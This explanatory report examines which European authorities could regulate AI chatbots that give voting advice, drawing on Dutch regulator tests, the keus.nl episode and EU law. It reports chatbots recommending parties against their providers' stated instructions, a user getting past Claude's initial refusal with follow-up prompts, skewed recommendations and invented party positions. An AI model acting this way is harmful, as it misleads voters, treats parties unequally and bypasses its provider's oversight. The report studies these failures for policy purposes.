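# Which regulators should oversee general-purpose AI assistants that give voting advice

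## What chatbot voting advice is, and which authorities have a claim to oversee it

Chatbot voting advice is the answer that a general-purpose assistant gives to someone who asks which party or candidate to vote for. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, are chatbots that companies offer for any task. Nobody built these products for elections, and no European authority is specifically responsible for supervising their answers to voters. The regulators of data protection, AI, online platforms and elections each have some claim to supervise those answers.

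In the days before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, BBC Wales asked six AI assistants how three invented voters should vote. One of the voters, Lauren, is a single lorry driver who rents a flat and worries about the cost of living and the National Health Service. The assistants had no other information about her. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, while Grok suggested Reform UK, which is well to the right of both. Some assistants declined at first, but after follow-up prompts all six recommended one or two parties to at least one invented voter, Summer reported in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*. They mostly agreed about the other two voters, in line with the beliefs that researchers had written into those profiles. They disagreed about Lauren, a floating voter who does not follow politics closely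 and therefore has the most use for advice.

### How a voting advice application reaches a match

Long before chatbots, voters could get automated help from voting advice applications, which are purpose-built tools that compare a user's answers with party positions by a published method. The Dutch StemWijzer began in 1989 as a paper booklet of 60 quotations from election programmes with a table for adding up the score, according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*. ProDemos, the partly state-funded civic education organisation behind it, counted more than 9.1 million completed questionnaires for the 2023 parliamentary election.

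Before any voter opens the site, editors draft statements from party programmes, voter research and news coverage, and the parties answer each one themselves. CDA's *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers* (2021), a guide from the Dutch Christian Democrats for their local branches, describes how the municipal version starts with a list of 50 statements, which goes to the parties. The statements on which they all agree drop out, and 25 to 30 remain. The national edition of October 2025 had 30, and ProDemos stressed in *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) that people made and checked all of it, without AI.

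A StemWijzer user responds to each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neither", and a party earns one point for each identical answer. Statements that the user marks as important count twice. Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, offers five possible answers and also places the user and the parties on a map with two axes, left to right and progressive to conservative. Verboom, Mchedlidze and colleagues reproduce the map in their study of its design.

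A third tool, EU&I, has published its full formula in *Calculating the nearest political party*. The formula converts answers into numbers: 0 for "completely disagree", 25 for "tend to disagree", 50 for neutral, 75 for "tend to agree" and 100 for "completely agree". The distance between a user and a party on each statement is the difference between their numbers. Users can multiply that distance by 2 for statements that matter more to them, or by 0.5 for those that matter less. The party with the smallest total distance is the best match.

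Here is that formula at work on three statements from StemWijzer's 2025 list. The voter, the parties and all their answers are made up.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easier to build homes on farmland | 75 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Make illegal residence a criminal offence | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Abolish the mortgage interest deduction | 100 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
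| Total | | | | 125 | 100 |

Party B wins with 100 points to Party A's 125. The result is reproducible, meaning that anyone with the answers and the formula will get the same two totals, today or in a year. They can also see why Party A lost, because the mortgage statement accounts for 100 of its 125 points. If Party A thinks the tool has its mortgage policy wrong, it knows which number to dispute.

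A reproducible result is not necessarily neutral. If the voter marks illegal residence as important, the gap to Party B on that statement doubles to 100, Party B's total rises to 150, and Party A wins. Party A also wins with equal weights under StemWijzer's scoring method, because it has two answers identical to the voter's and Party B has one. Louwerse and Rosema (2014) examined this dependence on the method of calculation in *The design effects of voting advice applications*. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes work on data from Smartvote, a Swiss tool, in which seemingly small choices of questions, weights and metric substantially changed the recommendations.

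Parties know this too, and the CDA guide advises branches to avoid "neither" even where their real position is nuanced, because in 2021 it was the least popular answer among voters on all 30 statements and so rarely earns a point. Outsiders can spot this kind of gaming because the parties' answers and the scoring rule are both public.

### How an assistant reaches an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, which produces text by predicting the most probable continuation of what it has received, based on patterns in its training data. The assistant has no fixed statements and no list of answers from the parties. In rough outline, when someone asks for voting advice, the model receives the user's message, usually with the company's standing instructions and sometimes with material from earlier chats. The assistant may run a web search and add the results. The model then generates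 a reply piece by piece, including the name of a party.

Each of these steps can change the answer. Without a search, the model has no information about promises that parties made after its training data ended. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) point out in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that earlier conversations can influence the answer, because few people open a new account to ask about an election. Companies also train their models with human feedback, and nobody can trace the effect of that training on a particular recommendation.

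Company policy does not reliably predict whether a chatbot will recommend a party. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Yet the models that Atkinson and Saproza tried were usually willing to recommend a party when pressed. Chatbots also sometimes give tactical advice, which a tool that only matches voters to candidates by their opinions cannot do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the mayor's office in Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman.

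Atkinson and Saproza compared a chatbot's voting advice with the results of a weighted distance formula much like EU&I's. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only these numbers and asked it which party each person should vote for. For the formula, they took party positions from a survey of political experts.

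Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70 percent of the voters. Just over half would have ended up with a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and about 12 percent with a party further away. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. That is a serious point in favour of assistants, because voting advice applications mostly attract the young, the highly educated and people interested in politics.

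But the errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, while the formula matched only 19 percent with it. For Die Linke, on the far left, the figures were 2 percent and 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with other parties of the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that the model may place the Christian Democrats nearer the centre on immigration than the experts do, but they cannot tell which. Their test also covered only three issues and supplied opinions as numbers, whereas a real user types something closer to Lauren's few facts.

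A regulator can check a voting advice application by reading its method and redoing the calculations, but to check an assistant it has to test from outside or obtain information from the company. The usual outside method is a voter profile test, which feeds an assistant invented voters with known party matches and counts the parties it recommends. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran one on four chatbots in October 2025. Its *AP warns* (2025) reported that one of the same two parties came first in over 56 percent of cases.

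### How many people ask

The most quoted Dutch figure comes from AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, which surveyed 1,220 people before the parliamentary election of October 2025. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) gives 10 percent as likely to ask an AI chatbot for advice, 13 percent as undecided and 77 percent as unlikely. Age made a large difference:

| Age | Likely | Might | Not likely |
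|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc extrapolates to about 1.8 million citizens and adds that the true number could be higher, since people tend to under-report habits they think others disapprove of. It could also be lower, because the question asked about advice on "political candidates, parties, or election issues", and someone who only wanted a housing policy explained could truthfully have answered "likely".

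Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, wrote that before the local elections of May 2026 one in seven UK voters were open to using chatbots to decide how to vote, and that nearly 5 percent had already done so. These figures come from a survey in *How AI is shaping elections*, by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, of 2,137 UK adults matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The exact figures are 14.1 percent and 4.5 percent, and they describe adults, not voters. The sample may well lean towards people who are comfortable with the technology, since 93.1 percent had used a chatbot before. Unlike AlgoSoc, Yousefi and colleagues found no significant age differences in the use of chatbots for political information. Respondents also trusted AI less for help with voting decisions than for most other political information.

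People's reports of what they did are better evidence of chatbot use than their answers about what they might do. After the Scottish Parliament election of the same month, University of Strathclyde researchers found that 7 percent of respondents had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for, including 13 percent of those aged 16 to 24. Actual use in Britain in 2026 was therefore probably around one adult in twenty, which is enough people to matter in a close race.

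The use of chatbots for political information seems to be growing. Yousefi and colleagues put the share of adults who get political information from chatbots at 20.3 percent, compared with 9 percent in a different sample in 2024. This use can have benefits. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. If regulators simply made assistants refuse political questions, people could therefore lose a useful way to learn about political issues.

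### Models, systems and services

Which authority can act depends partly on whether the law it enforces covers the model, the system or the service. The model is the trained network that predicts text. The system is the finished application around it, with an interface, the company's instructions and perhaps a search tool. The service is what the company offers to the public, with a measurable number of users. Gemini 3 Flash is a model, and the Gemini app that a voter opens on a phone is a system. OpenAI's ChatGPT is both a system and a service. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it has 159 million monthly users in the EU.

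The EU's AI Act regulates the first two layers separately. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act after its amendment in July 2026, lists "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" as separate things that a provider may place on the market. The same model can underlie both an assistant and an AI voting aid, a tool built on a language model and offered specifically to help people choose a party, but the two may have different supervisors. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive authority over systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A small Dutch company that built a voting aid on OpenAI's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

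The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, regulates services and places its strictest duties on those that the Commission designates as very large, from 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot that writes its own answers could count as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it should, and in August the Commission took the same view of ChatGPT.

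Data protection law does not fit neatly into any of the three layers because, unlike electoral law, which applies to activity connected with an election, it applies wherever a company processes personal data, whether in training a model or storing a chat.

| Authority | Main law | Who enforces it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities; the one in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases | Processing of personal data, including political views that a user types in |
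| AI | AI Act | The AI Office and national market surveillance authorities | Placing a model or system on the EU market; extra duties depend on a model's capabilities or a system's intended purpose |
| Platform | Digital Services Act | The Commission for very large services; national Digital Services Coordinators for others | Offering a regulated type of service, such as a search engine; the strictest duties follow designation |
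| Electoral | National election law | Electoral commissions, courts or ministries, depending on the country | Conduct that national law regulates around a vote, such as campaigning |

Some politicians want to keep electoral authorities out of voting advice, although these authorities look like the natural choice to oversee it. In June 2024 a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government to study how tools such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas could meet the safeguards of a democratic state under the rule of law. One speaker in the debate objected that the constitution protects free expression, and that the interior ministry should not become a "ministry of Truth" for voting aids. The dispute was about tools with published methods. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal, by contrast, banned chatbot voting advice outright in March 2026, as Erikson recounts.

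Four questions allow a fair comparison of such different authorities: who acted, under which legal power, what the authority could compel, and what changed before polling day. The legal power matters because an authority can publish a warning without using any, and because some authorities have more than one role. The AP, for instance, enforces data protection law and also describes itself as the coordinating supervisor of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The third question distinguishes authorities that can demand documents or order changes to a product from those that can only write a letter.

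Oversight is hardest around polling day, because a correction that arrives afterwards is of no use to people who have already voted. AlgoSoc notes that voters tend to consult advice tools in the last few days of a campaign, which leaves little time to react. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and the company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Any European election held between those dates will take place before the compliance deadline.

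## The Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025: a data protection authority tests four chatbots

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published a voter profile test of four chatbots and warned voters not to use them for voting advice. The AP issued the warning, which had little to do with personal data, in its other role as coordinating supervisor of algorithms and AI. In that role it can study a risk and publish the results, but it cannot make a company change its product.

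### How the AP tested the chatbots

The AP explained its reasons in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the February edition of its regular report on AI in the Netherlands. Journalists had described people who asked chatbots for voting advice and got slanted, arbitrary or wrong answers, and several studies had found political bias in chatbots. More people were also getting news from chatbots. The share was 5 percent of the whole population and 11 percent of those aged 18 to 34.

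The AP created its invented voters by using statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build sets of answers that each fitted one party. It gave these profiles to the chatbots, asked for the top three parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the profile's party. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) listed the four chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral.

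The task is hard for a chatbot because, unlike StemWijzer, it does not start with the parties' answers. It has to recall or look up where each party stands on issues such as farmland, illegal residence and the mortgage deduction, then compare those positions with the voter's answers. It may also skip the comparison and name a party that people with roughly these views tend to support, and nobody can tell from outside which it did.

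Press accounts disagree about the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 for each party in parliament, which makes 3,000 for 15 parties. Both figures could be right if the AP drew 100 profiles per party, or 1,500 in total, from each of the two tools, but this is a guess.

Whether there were 1,500 or 3,000 answers hardly matters for the main result. With 1,500 independent answers, chance alone would typically move a share of 56 percent by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. With 3,000, it would move it by about 1.8 points. Both shifts are far too small to explain what the AP found.

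A more important limitation is that the profiles covered only parties already in parliament, so at least 12 of the 27 parties in the election had no profile. The test therefore does not show how chatbots treat newcomers, which have the least coverage in the training data and perhaps the most to lose.

### Two parties with over half of the first choices

In over 56 percent of cases the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of greens and Labour led by Frans Timmermans. For one chatbot the share was above 80 percent. The AP did not name that chatbot in its press release, so voters who read it could not tell which product to be most careful with. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at about 30 percent of first choices and GroenLinks-PvdA at about 25 percent.

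A perfect chatbot would have put these two parties first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13.3 percent, because the test used the same number of profiles for each of 15 parties. The four chatbots together put them first more than four times as often.

At least 43 percent of all first choices did not match the party behind the profile. Only 13.3 percent of the profiles belonged to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. Even if the chatbots got every one of those right, the remaining 43 percentage points of first choices for these two parties must have come from profiles that belonged to other parties.

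| | First choices for the two parties together | Average for each of the other 13 | Minimum share of wrong first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | 13% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Four chatbots together | 56% | 3.4% | 43% |
| The most concentrated chatbot | 80% | 1.5% | 67% |
| The other three, on average | 48% | 4.0% | 35% |

The last row excludes the worst chatbot, because a single bad product could have produced an alarming average. Assuming that each chatbot answered the same number of profiles, the other three still named one of two parties as their first choice nearly half the time.

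Forecasters expected the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats, but the parties' size doesn't fully explain how often the chatbots named them. According to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025), polls gave the two only a little over a third of the vote between them. A chatbot that ignored the voter profiles and recommended parties in proportion to the polls would have named these two less often than the real chatbots did, even though the real ones had each voter's opinions.

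The chatbots ranked D66 (liberal and centrist), the VVD (conservative-liberal), the SP (socialist) and the PvdD (the Party for the Animals) first much less often. They almost never ranked four other parties first: the BBB, which grew out of farmers' protests, the Christian Democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP, and DENK, which draws much of its support from Dutch people with a migration background. According to the AP, this happened even when the answers in a profile exactly matched the party's views.

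The finding about exact matches is the most damaging because it does not depend on the formula used to calculate a match. If a voter gives the same answer as the CDA on every statement, the distance between them is zero in EU&I's formula and the score is the maximum in StemWijzer's. No reasonable formula would rank another party above the CDA for that voter, though another party could tie with it.

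### Political bias or poor matching

The AP found that the chatbots favoured both ends of the political spectrum over the centre. They recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to most right-wing conservative ones, and almost never recommended parties in the middle. The AP called this a "stofzuigereffect", or vacuum cleaner effect.

The chatbots' wrong recommendations went mostly to two parties, so simple incompetence does not explain the results either. If the chatbots had just matched badly and guessed when unsure, their mistakes would have been spread more or less evenly across all 15 parties, and the CDA would have received some wrong recommendations to make up for the right ones it lost. This is probably best described as poor matching with a strong pattern, which harms particular parties whether or not anyone intended it. International IDEA's *Netherlands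 Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* quotes the AP's view that the chatbots were "clearly" but "not deliberately" biased.

Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that because language models predict likely words, they match a voter at one end of the spectrum with a party that fits that end and "seems like a safe choice". They may also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. This would explain the CDA's trouble, since a centrist voter resembles the supporters of several parties.

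Media coverage does not explain as well why the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with comparatively little coverage, surprisingly often. If coverage alone determined the recommendations, the chatbots should have recommended JA21 rarely and the CDA, which supplied Dutch prime ministers for decades, often. Coverage may still explain why they recommended the PVV more often than parties close to it, but then something else must have helped JA21. Perhaps a model can more easily match a list of opinions to a party with a plain position on the right than to a party that stands for compromise. The AP's published results do not show which explanation is correct.

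Atkinson and Saproza found only part of this pattern in their German test of Gemini. The AfD gained mostly at the expense of other right-wing parties, much as the PVV did, but Die Linke made no similar gain on the left. A pull towards the largest far-right party therefore appeared in two countries, under different methods. The pull towards a single left-wing party may be specific to the Netherlands or to the AP's set-up.

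The AP attributed the shortcomings to the way AI chatbots work, which suggests that better products would not help much. In the German test, however, Gemini's answers matched the formula's for just under 70 percent of voters, while the chatbots in the AP's test could have been right at most 57 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, because Germany has fewer parties to confuse and the test there covered only three issues. Still, it gives some reason to think that accuracy depends on the model and the task, and that testing four products in one autumn cannot settle what chatbots in general can do.

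The cause matters to a regulator because different causes call for different remedies. Suppose a researcher gave a chatbot the parties' own answers to the 30 statements along with the voter's. If its recommendations became accurate, the problem was missing knowledge, and a company could fix it by supplying good sources. If the chatbot still recommended the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA too often, more information would not help, and refusing to recommend parties would look like the safer remedy.

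Some developers have already tried using better sources. Before the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, an AI voting aid that answers questions about parties from their manifestos. If a manifesto does not cover a subject, the bot tells the user so. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that this made it less biased than ChatGPT, but that a determined user could still push it into biased answers. In the Netherlands, Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped to develop a more restricted chatbot, which explains the statements and difficult terms to voters. Researchers write its answers in advance, so it generates no text that could be wrong, but it can explain only what they anticipated.

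### What the test leaves out

The AP used StemWijzer and Kieskompas as the standard for judging the chatbots, although parties have reasons to answer such tools strategically, as the CDA's guide for its branches shows. If a party takes a firmer line in StemWijzer than in its programme, chatbot advice based on the programme may justifiably differ from the tool's. This could explain some minor mismatches, but hardly why four quite different parties almost disappeared from the chatbots' advice.

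The AP's voter profiles are a bigger problem, because hardly anyone gives a chatbot 30 policy positions. Lauren, the BBC's invented Welsh voter, had only two stated worries. The liberal Democrat in Los Angeles whom The Philadelphia Inquirer interviewed began by photographing her ballot and asking Claude whom to vote for. A chatbot that cannot match a voter to the right party from 30 opinions would probably do worse with two.

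For some parties, though, the AP's method may have made the chatbots look worse than they are in practice. Many SGP supporters vote for the party because they are orthodox Protestants, and a real one might well mention that in the first sentence, but a list of opinions on housing and taxes leaves it out. Such a list also leaves out the experience of discrimination that may lead someone to vote for DENK, or the life on a farm that may lead someone to vote for the BBB. A chatbot might easily suggest these parties once it has the fact that matters most. Adding a line of biography to each profile would be a simple way to test this.

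The AP's average also counts SGP profiles as heavily as PVV profiles, although the PVV has far more voters. That is a fair way to test whether chatbots give every party the same chance, but estimating how many people would get bad advice requires weighting each party's error rate by the size of its electorate. The overall error rate would then probably be lower, since the two favoured parties have many supporters, who were presumably the most likely to get the right answer.

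The main figures also count only first choices, although the AP had asked for three. As a result, the 56 percent figure does not distinguish between two different harms. A CDA voter who gets the CDA in second place has received worse advice than StemWijzer would give, but might still read up on the party and vote for it, while one who does not see the party in the top three may never consider it.

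Chatbots change over time while keeping the same name. In its press release and February report, the AP described the products it tested only as four well-known chatbots. In October 2025, "ChatGPT" meant whichever model OpenAI was running under that name, with whatever instructions and search tools it had switched on. The AP noted in the February report that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all released new models within the previous six months. These models did better on standard tests, but the AP saw no consistent progress on their tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. The 56 percent figure therefore describes the products as they were in autumn 2025, and a regulator who wants to rely on it in a later election has to run the test again.

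These objections limit what can be concluded from the numbers, but they don't show that the chatbots were suitable voting aids in October 2025. The AP had good evidence that four popular products treated parties very unequally and failed even on easy cases, but much weaker evidence about how many actual voters they were misleading.

### What the AP asked for

The AP warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice, because nobody can check how they reach an answer. It also called on providers to prevent their systems from being used for this purpose. Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, said the problem concerned the integrity of free and fair elections, since people might unknowingly get advice to vote for a party that did not suit them best.

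Van der Burgt told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots already refuse some requests, such as those for help with improvised weapons, and that the AP wanted a similar mechanism for voting advice. A company might be able to add one within days by changing the instructions it gives to the model. But users might still get around the refusal. Claude at first declined to tell the voter in Los Angeles whom to choose. She then asked it to look for well-regarded progressive groups and help her work out strategic options, and it sent her links to voter guides.

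It is also hard to say exactly what a chatbot should refuse to answer. The AP accepted that chatbots can make election information more accessible, so it did not want them to refuse every political question. It is easy to distinguish a request for information, such as "Which parties want to abolish the mortgage interest deduction?", from a request for advice, such as "Which party should I vote for?" But a user who asks which parties want to abolish the deduction, build on farmland and leave illegal residence unpunished can effectively get a voting recommendation.

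The AP's distinction between voting advice and information is difficult to defend. The AP wrote in its press release that Kieskompas and StemWijzer "do not give voting advice" and merely offer information about which parties best fit a user's preferences. Many users will not notice the difference, because they answer 30 questions and see a party at the top of a list. The AP argued more convincingly that anyone can check how these tools reach a result.

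Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, similarly thinks that people should ask chatbots about parties but not get recommendations from them, though for a different reason. In research with voters, Zhu found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Voters often click an answer at random when they do not understand a statement in a voting advice application, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms.

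The AP added that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. It is a separate legal question whether the act classes a general-purpose assistant as high-risk, and those requirements did not yet apply in October 2025.

The companies made little visible response. *Fact check*, published on the day of the election, includes no comment from any of the four. The AP wrote in February that providers had earlier announced measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but that these measures often did not work. For example, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in 2024 not to recommend candidates, yet the AP still recorded voting recommendations from it.

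### Why there was a warning and no order

The study came from the AP's department for the coordination of algorithms, which monitors and regularly reports on how AI affects fundamental rights and public values. As coordinating supervisor, the AP looks for the most important risks that cut across sectors, and its tasks are to observe, analyse and publish. It said the chatbot study likewise aimed to spot early trends in transparency, explainability and arbitrariness.

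The AP can be much tougher when it enforces data protection law. It has fined the Dutch tax authority several times for discriminatory data processing and risk selection, and has kept it under intensified supervision since 2024. In 2025 it examined the tax authority's selection models and urgently asked for a plan to make them comply with the law. The AP took no comparable action against the chatbot companies. In its press release it did not accuse any of them of breaking the GDPR, and its test would have been an odd basis for such a charge, because the voters were invented and a wrong recommendation to one of them involved no real person's data.

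The Netherlands had not yet passed the national law needed to set up supervision under the AI Act, which might have seemed a more natural source of power. In February 2026, the AP was still urging the next government to hurry. It had no settled funding for its AI Act work that year and expected a decision only in the second quarter. In its overview of how well the country was managing AI, it had just downgraded its rating of the powers and rules for supervising AI systems from "needs attention" to "insufficient progress".

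The electoral authorities were no better placed to act. According to International IDEA, the main tasks of the Kiesraad, the Dutch Electoral Council, are to register party names and logos, check and number the candidate lists, and determine the result. Advice to voters is not among them. The AP issued a warning, the one instrument it had, and this did at least attract attention. News organisations in several countries reported it, and International IDEA's account of the election recorded the chatbots' advice as a form of misinformation.

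The AP's warning came eight days before the vote, which suited voters better than companies. It could reach people just as they began to look for advice, though how many heeded it is unknown. The companies had about a week to respond to a request they were free to ignore. Four months later, the AP was still calling for effective measures, this time ahead of the municipal elections of March 2026.

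The election result is weak evidence of how much influence the chatbots had. D66 narrowly beat the PVV, with both on just under 17 percent of the vote. The chatbots had put the PVV first far more often than D66. This advice did not win the PVV the election, but it could still have won the party some votes. Even a small effect would matter in a race this close, and comparing the chatbots' advice with the result cannot detect one.

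A Dutch court case from the same period showed that a binding order against a large technology company was possible by a different route. Partly with elections in mind, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta for making it too hard for Instagram and Facebook users to choose a timeline that was not based on profiling. The judge found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act and gave it two weeks to change its apps or face penalty payments of up to €5 million.

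Neither the AP nor the ACM, the Dutch Digital Services Coordinator, could have enforced the act in that case. Meta is established in Ireland and its platforms count as very large, so enforcement falls to the Irish regulator and the Commission. A private organisation could go directly to a national court because the act is an EU regulation. Meta appealed against the two-week deadline and obtained an extension to 31 December, two months after the election.

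## The Dutch municipal elections of March 2026: no authority with power to act

On 13 March 2026, five days before the Dutch municipal elections, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that no Dutch authority had the power to act against AI voting aids that fail to give reliable, transparent and understandable information. An MP had raised the matter after a website called keus.nl gave voters false information about their local parties.

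### An AI voting aid with the wrong parties

Keus.nl was an AI voting aid that Mark Keus, an IT specialist, built on Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 news media reported that AI voting aids were misleading voters in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and most of the coverage concerned keus.nl. According to Particle.news' *AI Voting Tool Keus.nl Pulled Offline After Errors Trigger Political Scrutiny*, a summary of press reports, the site recommended parties from Elburg to people in Tilburg, more than 100 kilometres away. In Waalwijk and De Ronde Venen it listed groups that were not standing. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a note from interior ministry officials to Heerma, also mentions media reports that AI voting aids covered subjects over which a municipal council has no say.

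Municipal elections are harder for a language model than national ones because every municipality has its own set of parties. In *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, Heerma (2026) sent parliament a plan to test a new ballot paper in eleven municipalities, where the number of parties ranged from 4 to 18. Many local parties have little more than a small website and a few newspaper articles for a model to learn from, and some share a name with unrelated parties elsewhere. A model that predicts likely text can easily name a plausible party from the wrong municipality.

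Still, this is one of the easier errors to catch. Candidate lists are public, so ordinary software could compare each party in a generated answer with the list for that municipality and reject any that is not on it. Such a filter is more dependable than an instruction, which the model may not follow. But it would not stop the tool from recommending a party on the ballot that opposes what the voter wants. Keus said that the model's invented answers left gaps he could not repair, and that each fix created new errors.

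Keus took the site offline himself, with a message saying that it had been an interesting experiment with AI but still had too many flaws. He counted 70,766 uses. Probably fewer voters than that used the site, since journalists and party members must have tried it too, some of them many times. Keus also reported insults, threats and warnings of legal action from political parties.

Public criticism therefore got a faulty product withdrawn before polling day without any authority's help. This worked because keus.nl had a single maker, who ran it as an experiment and could close it without losing a business. OpenAI is very unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT because a local party in Waalwijk complains. The process was also unfair to Keus. A regulator would have had to tell him which errors to fix and let him respond, and he could have challenged its decision in court.

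### The AP's second study: local parties almost disappear

General-purpose assistants had the opposite problem of hardly mentioning local parties. For its second study, the AP tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, adding Claude to the products from its October study. Fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble. A company blog is a weak source for an exact figure, but the main finding is more secure because *voting aid*, NL Times' collection of stories on the subject, includes a 12 March headline about the regulator's warning that chatbots ignore local parties.

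Local parties often win a large share of the vote in Dutch municipalities. Suppose they are the best match for 25 of every 100 voters in a town, but a chatbot recommends them to only one. Even if that recommendation is correct, the chatbot advises the other 24 to vote for a party that suits them less well. They may not notice, because the national parties it recommends instead are familiar and probably on the local ballot too.

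Beeble does not report how many of the AP's test voters belonged with a local party, so a minimum error rate for the chatbots cannot be calculated, although it could be for the October test. But the share of such voters would have to be tiny for a figure below 1 percent to be accurate.

The October test did not show how chatbots handle parties with little national coverage. The second study suggests that they handle them badly, and it makes a lack of training data a more convincing explanation than it seemed in October. There may be other causes. A chatbot without the user's location can only suggest national parties, and one that has the location may still fail to search for local candidates.

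Beeble adds that the chatbots sometimes made up parties' positions or stated the opposite of what their manifestos said. This is a risk for national parties as well, since a party's branch in Leiden may take a position on a local building project that appears nowhere in the national programme. A chatbot that infers the branch's position from national politics may get it wrong.

As in October, the AP could warn voters but not order a company to change anything. The ministry's note shows that the AP was due to hand the report to Heerma during a visit on 12 March, six days before the vote. That left the companies less time than the eight days they had in October.

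### Why no authority could act

On 20 February, Mirjam Bikker, leader of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, put thirteen questions to the interior minister, Heerma. In the twelfth, she asked who was responsible for investigation and enforcement, and whether they had the legal tools and staff to act quickly. Heerma replied on 13 March that no authority had the legal power to act against AI voting aids that fell short of the principles of reliable, transparent and understandable information (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*).

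Some laws still applied to AI voting aids. The AP could have enforced the GDPR if keus.nl had mishandled its users' political opinions. A party might also have sued Keus over false statements about the party. Bikker asked about liability, first for wrong information in general and then for these tools. Both times, Heerma referred her to an earlier answer that does not discuss liability, which left open whether the parties that had threatened Keus with legal action had a case.

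Heerma explained the state's absence mainly by saying that the government has to stay neutral in the public debate around an election. Voting aids are part of that debate, he said, so the government had never taken a role in them or tried to influence them. There is a good argument for staying neutral. Heerma belongs to the CDA, one of the parties that the chatbots almost never ranked first in October. If he had ordered OpenAI to change ChatGPT's recommendations, other parties could reasonably have suspected him of helping his own.

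But this is mainly an argument against giving the power to a minister. An independent authority could hold it instead, as the AP does for data protection. Neutrality is also a poor reason to leave factual errors uncorrected. Whether a party is on the ballot in Waalwijk is a matter of fact, so an authority could require a voting aid to list the right parties without judging their policies.

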